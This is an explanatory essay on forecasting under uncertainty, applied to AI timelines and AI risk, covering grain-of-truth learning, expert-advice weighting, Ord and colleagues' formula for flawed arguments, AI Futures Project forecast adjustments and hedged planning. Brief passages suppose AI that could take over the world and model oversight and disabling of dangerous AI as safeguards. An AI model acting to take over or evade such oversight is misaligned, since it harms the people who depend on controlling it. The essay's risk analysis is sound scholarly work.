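Game theorists have studied what happens when the truth has some probability from the start. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who play the same game repeatedly. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if she gives positive probability to the strategy her opponent actually uses. If this holds for every player, and each makes the best choice given her beliefs, they will eventually predict the play accurately and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

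The condition is hard to meet because each player is also trying to predict the others. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or the opponent's first defection, then always defect. The best response to such beliefs is also a strategy of this kind, so each player's list includes the strategy the other uses. If they add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list. The best response to uncertainty over a set of strategies is usually more complicated than any strategy in the set.

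Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a very large set that contains every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best responses of players who reason about the whole set. They used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that reports whether a program is more likely than some threshold to give a certain output, even when the program itself uses the device. A program could contradict the oracle by checking which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then giving the other one. The oracle prevents this by answering at random in such cases, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

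No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can only approximate one, by producing provisional answers that eventually settle, with no sign of when they have. Leike and colleagues call the result "purely theoretical". They also found that a grain of truth is not enough when players don't know what game they are in. If a player is almost certain that any departure from her habits will bring permanent disaster, she never experiments and so never collects the evidence that would correct her. In forecasting terms, her list of hypotheses includes the truth, but a wrong weight keeps her from learning it.

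Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that players who do this come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Their paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known game. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor acknowledge this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and prove that case too, with the same computational requirements.

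An AI forecaster could imitate this by giving some probability to every account that a program could express. The truth would then be on her list if any program can describe it. A common prior halves an account's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it, so an account that takes 1,000 bits would start at $2^{-1000}$. In the release example, each release favors the true rate over B by about half a bit. An account that started 1,000 bits behind B would therefore need nearly 1,900 releases to catch up, and the forecaster had 20.

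### Predicting without a true hypothesis

Computer scientists have developed methods that don't require any hypothesis to be true. In prediction with expert advice, an "expert" is anything that produces forecasts, such as a person, an AI model or the rule that nothing will change. The forecaster starts with equal weights on $N$ experts and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. When the outcome is known, she multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-s/2}$, where $s$ is that expert's squared error, and repeats this for the next question. After $T$ questions, her total squared error satisfies

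$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - o_t)^2 \;\le\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{i,t} - o_t)^2 + 2\ln N$$

Here $p_t$ is her forecast, $p_{i,t}$ is the forecast of expert $i$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, whatever causes them, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing her forecasts. The weights are not probabilities that an expert is right, so their adding up to one does no harm when every expert is wrong.

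The method guarantees only that she will do nearly as well as the best expert. B's total squared error over the 20 releases is 5, so if A and B are her experts, hers can't exceed about 6.4. Someone who had forecast 90% every time would have had a total of 1.8. She could add an expert that simply forecasts the success rate so far, with no theory of why models beat the line. Her error could then exceed the best expert's by up to 2.2 instead of 1.4, but that increase is small if the new expert is much better. More elaborate versions of the method compare her with the best sequence of experts that changes a few times, which is useful if different rules work in different periods.

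The guarantee becomes useful only after many questions. With ten experts, the total extra error is at most 4.6. That is less than 0.005 per question over 1,000 questions, but 0.23 per question over 20, almost as much as the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The forecaster also needs to see each result before making the next forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected all its forecasts before any of the answers were known, so this method could not have improved them as results came in.

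The formula puts no useful limit on error for a question that resolves only once, such as whether AI will be able to do all human work by 2040. With just two experts, it allows an extra error of 1.4, which is more than the largest possible squared error on a single question, 1.

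## How far to trust a particular forecast

Methods for combining forecasts give no useful guarantee on a question that resolves only once. Anyone who relies on a forecast for such a question must judge how likely its argument is to be sound, and what to expect if it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine these two judgments in one formula. They wrote it for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, but it applies to any probability, including the chance that AI reaches a given level of capability by 2030.

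### The formula for a flawed argument

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors calculated that number on the assumption that their own argument was correct. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

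The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A reader of the report learns only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose she thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. This adds one in a million to her estimate, making it about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

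A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic for many arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors.

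An argument can fail in its background theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues prefer this division to the one between model and parameter uncertainty, which omits plain mistakes. If the theory has a 99% chance of being good enough, the model 95% and the calculations 99%, the whole argument has about a 93% chance of being sound. Models can fail even in fields with excellent theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model.

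Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, reasoning that stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. But the analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists calculated.

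The argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was tiny, putting it below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure.

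*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a black hole from the newer Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is so much larger that this figure gives almost no information about the risk. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a probability, but admitted that people have very little idea what the right one is.

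"Probing the Improbable" recommends adding separate arguments instead of polishing one. The study of whether black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be dangerous used three. The first was that any black holes would decay almost at once. The second was that black holes that didn't decay would probably keep their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have done noticeable harm. The third was that, even if both of those arguments failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

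### A safety argument and a timeline model

Suppose an AI company argues that a new system has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing some serious harm. An outside reviewer thinks the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the harm would then have a 10% chance of happening. Her total is

$$0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

This is about 1 in 900, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company halved the 1 in 10,000 by improving its calculation, the total would fall by less than 5%. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut the total by about 45%. Adding a second argument that reached the same figure and had an independent 1% chance of a flaw would lower the total to about 1 in 9,100. But if half of the possible flaws would affect both arguments, the total would fall only to about 1 in 1,700.

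The same formula has a much smaller effect on a typical timeline forecast. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that AI will reach some level by 2030. A forecaster thinks it is 80% likely that the model is close enough to the truth for this question, and she would put the chance at 20% if it weren't. Her forecast is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

The danger estimate rose about elevenfold, while this forecast fell by ten percentage points. With 80% trust in the model, the forecast must stay between 56% and 76%, whatever the fallback estimate.

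| Chance by 2030 if the model is wrong | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 74% |

Choosing the fallback forecast is the hard part, because "the model is wrong" is no more specific than the catch-all hypothesis. In practice, the forecaster has to use whatever else she knows, such as surveys, other models or the usual speed of technological change.

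### How the AI Futures authors adjusted their model

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's output and its authors' personal forecasts, so readers can see how the authors adjust the output. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

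He did not say how much he trusted the model, but the formula limits the possible values. If he trusted it 80%, his figures imply a fallback of 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2035. If he trusted it 50%, they imply 50% and 70%. He can't have trusted it more than about 86%, because then even a fallback of zero would have left the 2030 forecast above 60%. Readers could evaluate the adjustment more easily if he had published his trust and his fallback separately.

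Halstead adjusted the model in both directions for the stage after the Automated Coder. The model left out the automation of hardware research, so in some simulations he capped this stage at ten, five or two years. It might also have left out steps that can't be sped up, so in a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months. These changes are better than a general shift toward later dates because each corrects for a particular omission.

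By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the output of his version of the model, partly because the model's three methods agreed. He also moved his date one month earlier.

Eli Lifland had made a larger adjustment the year before. The April 2025 model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his personal median was 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate and that he was glad he had adjusted. He planned to adjust again, but by less, because the new model was better tested.

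Three months later this verdict looked much weaker. Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would almost certainly be able to do its own programming, so if they are right, December 2028 was too late and 2030 was even less accurate. No superhuman coder existed in August or November, so both times Lifland could compare his old forecast only with a newer one. Neither comparison shows whether the adjustment was good.

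The published figures are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, as the forecasters clarified in August. Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 60% but sees a 25% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to delay the Automated Coder beyond January 2030. That person's forecast should be 45%, which is 75% of 60%.

### Which way doubt should push

A forecaster who doubts a forecast should move its probability toward what they would believe without that forecast. This usually means raising an extremely low probability, because nearly every alternative is higher, and likewise lowering an extremely high one.

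Sometimes doubt about a model should not change the forecast. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who enters a lottery with a billion players. Someone might have rigged the lottery, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. His chance of winning is therefore one in a billion whether or not the lottery is fair.

A 70% chance by 2030 is not extreme, so whether to raise or lower it depends on what the model probably left out. One argument for later dates is that modelers can easily overlook obstacles nobody has met yet. Until shortly before the August update, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to train new AI systems with each improved method, which made its fastest scenarios too fast. Lifland also suspected that good training data would be harder to produce than the model assumed. And companies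 promised driverless cars years before they could deliver them.

Most of the AI forecasts compared above were too slow, which is a reason to expect earlier dates. Modelers can overlook shortcuts as easily as obstacles, and Cotra's catch-all covered only obstacles. But most of the forecasts that were too slow erred for the same reason, and forecasters who know about fast progress in language models may already have corrected for it.

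Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he attributes it to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that human extinction through AI is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

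Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, would not make the chance of that 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely and a more inventive person could lower the figure by adding harmless ones. Past frequencies don't settle the risk from AI either. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But in about a dozen cases in human evolution, by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species wiped out the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100%.

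He later applied the point to timelines. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he complains that critics who found the model imperfect kept believing AI was far away, even though, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, the model could be wrong in either direction.

Alexander shows that uncertainty doesn't justify calm, but it isn't evidence of danger either. His rule for total ignorance, which is to give any statement a 50% chance, doesn't always work. Someone who knew nothing about timelines would have to give 50% each to arrival in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which adds up to 150%.

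A safety argument may also fail because conditions change. *Don't Worry*, a post on Anders Sandberg's blog, gives the example of nuclear chain reactions. Natural uranium does not explode, but this did not establish what engineers could do with plutonium, or with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons and so helps a reaction continue. The post compares this with the argument that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. Evidence from today's AI supports that argument only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. Even if AI always makes some mistakes, it may still be reliable enough to do harm.

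Whether a forecast is too early or too late is a separate question from how much harm the error would do. Preparing too late for powerful AI could let companies release dangerous systems without safeguards, while preparing too early mainly wastes effort. Sarma and colleagues make this argument but warn that, taken to an extreme, it could justify almost any spending on precautions. Premature rules could favor large companies over small ones, and nobody can measure how much research they would discourage. A planner can therefore reasonably prepare for an early date that she considers unlikely, but she should not report it as her forecast.

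### Broad timelines

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the formula, recommends a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

Ord argues for wide ranges because well-informed people give very different dates, and each has evidence and experience that others lack. Someone who chooses a narrow range has to assume that she is right and most of these people are wrong. Many experts also give wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly every mental task, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030,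 and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks that if this forecast were summarized as "four years", most people would wrongly take it to mean three to five years.

One objection to a range of 3 to 100 years is that almost no outcome would count against it, so it seems to give little guidance. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the mean or median may also give decision makers little information when growth is exponential, because uncertainty expands so fast. Sarma and colleagues add that even an exact probability doesn't show whether a particular action would change that probability.

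Ord recommends using the whole distribution of arrival dates. He considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. Suppose the book would do three times as much good as the best quick project, but none if AI came first. In expectation, it would still do 2.4 times as much good. It would remain the better choice until the chance of AI arriving within five years passed two thirds, so the author needs to know only whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

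A wide range can still be wrong. Ord's range implies a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. In November, AI Futures forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The definitions differ and Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, but someone planning for 2027 would act very differently on these two forecasts. Expert disagreement is a stronger reason for a wide range when the experts have the same evidence. If some of them haven't seen an important result, their forecasts may just be out of date.

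### How an average depends on the way models are divided

A forecaster who finds both views plausible might average them. If she uses 10% for Ord and 50% for the AI Futures Project and weights them equally, she gets 30%. If she counts the project's six authors separately, she gets about 44%. The second method counts the same evidence six times, because the authors share a model and much of their data.

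The draft essay *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* shows how much a single unlikely model can contribute to an average. P(doom) commonly means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Harriet, an imaginary forecaster, gives a 5% probability to a model in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to one in which the chance is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is practically zero. Her weighted average is 5.7%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the model she thinks least likely.

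Harriet's 5.7% depends heavily on the weights she gives the three models. With equal weights, it would be about 34%. If she then split the middle model into three versions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and weighted all five models equally, it would fall to about 21%. She can avoid this effect by dividing the middle model's original 70% weight among its three versions, which keeps the average at 5.7%.

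In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds the same problem in a model of four safeguards against destruction by AI. Technical limits might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happened, developers might align the AI, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. Someone with no idea how well they work might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the total risk $0.5^4$, or 6.25%.

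But people may need AI to oversee other AI, which works only if they have aligned it. If half of all oversight depends on alignment, oversight has only a 25% chance of working when alignment fails, and the total risk rises to 9.4%. If a third depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%. Adding one safeguard nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of working, halves the original figure to 3.1%, and adding four reduces it to 0.4%. All these figures come from someone who claims to know nothing about how well any safeguard works, yet the highest is about 27 times the lowest.

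The draft essay's title refers to a more extreme case, in which a journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that we live in a computer simulation that someone will shut down. The cosmologist says he doesn't know. When the journalist presses him for numbers, he spreads his belief evenly over 100 orders of magnitude, with 1% between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{-99}$ and so on up to 1% between one tenth and one. His median is $10^{-50}$, but his average is about 1 in 230, nearly all of it from the two highest ranges. The journalist prints the average as the cosmologist's prediction.

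The essay suggests that such averaging favors dangers that nobody can disprove. The journalist replies that if the cosmologist really gives 1% to a world with a serious risk of shutdown, the total can't be much smaller than 1%. The journalist's arithmetic is correct, but the cosmologist's numbers are at fault. As a commenter points out, the result depends on an arbitrary lower limit. If the cosmologist had stopped at $10^{-10}$, the average would have been about 1 in 23. A standard statistical method for representing ignorance about a probability gives an average of 1 in 2. The cosmologist had no good reason to give 1% to the highest range, so he should have questioned that figure before averaging.

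Averaging predicted dates also hides disagreement. If one model predicts that AI will arrive around 2028 and another around 2060, the average date is 2044, which is unlikely under either model. A forecaster should instead average the probabilities for each year, and show the separate forecasts next to the result.

### Tests for a forecast

A simple way to test a forecast is to vary each input over its plausible range and see how much the result changes. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR also had other evidence, much of it redacted, but a forecast that relies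 on the 1.9 figure should also give its results for 1.1 and 2.9.

Testing a model's inputs does not test its form, so a forecaster should also fit at least one rival account. For METR's report, the two accounts are the compounding acceleration Cotra extrapolated and the one-time gain Nostalgebraist suspects. Nostalgebraist adds that progress in the best AI models overall has not sped up twice, which would have made it four times as fast as the original trend.

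Anthropic's combined score was rising by about 29 points a year after the change. With a one-time gain, it would rise by another 29 points over the next year. If the rate doubled smoothly over that year, the score would rise by about 42 points. After six months the predicted gains would be about 14 and 17 points, so results from the first half of 2027 may not show which account is right.

A forecaster's past record also helps, but only if the old questions resemble the new one. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but poorly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI. A published scenario may also differ from the forecaster's median prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, and others on the team had medians up to the early 2030s. The story was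 closer to an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so a 2027 without its events would not by itself refute their forecasts.

AI Futures Project also uses its forecasting record to correct its dates. *AI 2027* described a year in which AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence. The project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The correction changes only the speed of events, so it would not help if their sequence were wrong.

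A forecaster's revisions also help show how far to trust a forecast. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Movement in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should revise now. The size of the revisions is more worrying, because METR's November report implied a speed-up that was very unlikely even under his August model. Several surprises of that size would show that his stated ranges were too narrow.

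Outsiders should also try to reproduce the result. Ord and colleagues consider this the most effective way to remove errors, and they suggest pairing the forecasters with a "red team" that tries to prove them wrong. Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models of AI progress, and that nobody systematically checks the models' code. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* was an exception. Titotal acknowledges in the preface that a revised version of the forecast answered some of the objections, but maintains that most still applied.

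A forecaster should write down in advance what would show that she was wrong. Sarma and colleagues suggest that longer timelines would need to be revised if AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It requires progress to reach twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

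Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said it might be about to. The disagreement shows how hard it is to define a clear threshold, especially one that depends on what caused a change. Nostalgebraist could agree that progress has doubled but deny that AI was the reason. There is less room to disagree about something anyone can measure, such as next year's gain in a published score.

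### Plans that need no exact date

People often have to act before anyone can settle such disputes. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the risk just because the volcano will probably stay quiet. Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake, because by then only the crudest responses would be possible.

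A planner can hedge by dividing effort among several possible arrival dates for powerful AI. Suppose a funder has three plans and scores the good each would do if powerful AI arrived early or late. A plan's regret is how far its score falls below the best score available for the date that occurs.

| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures only | 10 | 2 | 10 |
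| Long-term projects only | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| A mixture | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The mixture is never the best plan once the date is known, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. It also has the highest expected score when the chance of early arrival is between 36% and 67%. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% would choose it almost regardless of which author she believed. One who accepts 10% would choose long-term projects for their higher expected score, unless she cared more about limiting her worst-case regret. The scores are invented, but a real planner could do the same calculation to find out whether a dispute about dates affects her choice.

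Ord thinks governments should put more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. They may be neglecting work that takes years to pay off, such as founding research fields or training students.

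Robust decision making extends the comparison to many possible futures. Planners look for measures that do reasonably well in most of them, then search for the conditions in which each would fail. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and channels for international coordination as useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or by an unexpected route. Strict safety rules that take effect soon make sense mainly if the date is early, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs mainly if it is late. But the list of futures can be incomplete, like a forecaster's set of hypotheses, so a plan can look robust only because nobody thought of the future in which it fails.

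A government that can respond fast needs less foresight. If it takes 18 months to set up a testing program and the first clear warning comes six months before the danger, the program will be a year late. Preparing the staff, legal powers and funding in advance could shorten the 18 months. Sarma and colleagues propose that different signs trigger different responses. Security measures should begin when a model first shows a dangerous ability in testing, before its release, while help for workers can wait until job losses are measured if the programs already exist.

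They also caution against automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any sudden change in policy. If the earliest forecasts are right, many of the recommended preparations would not be ready in time, so they advise starting with those that can be finished quickly.
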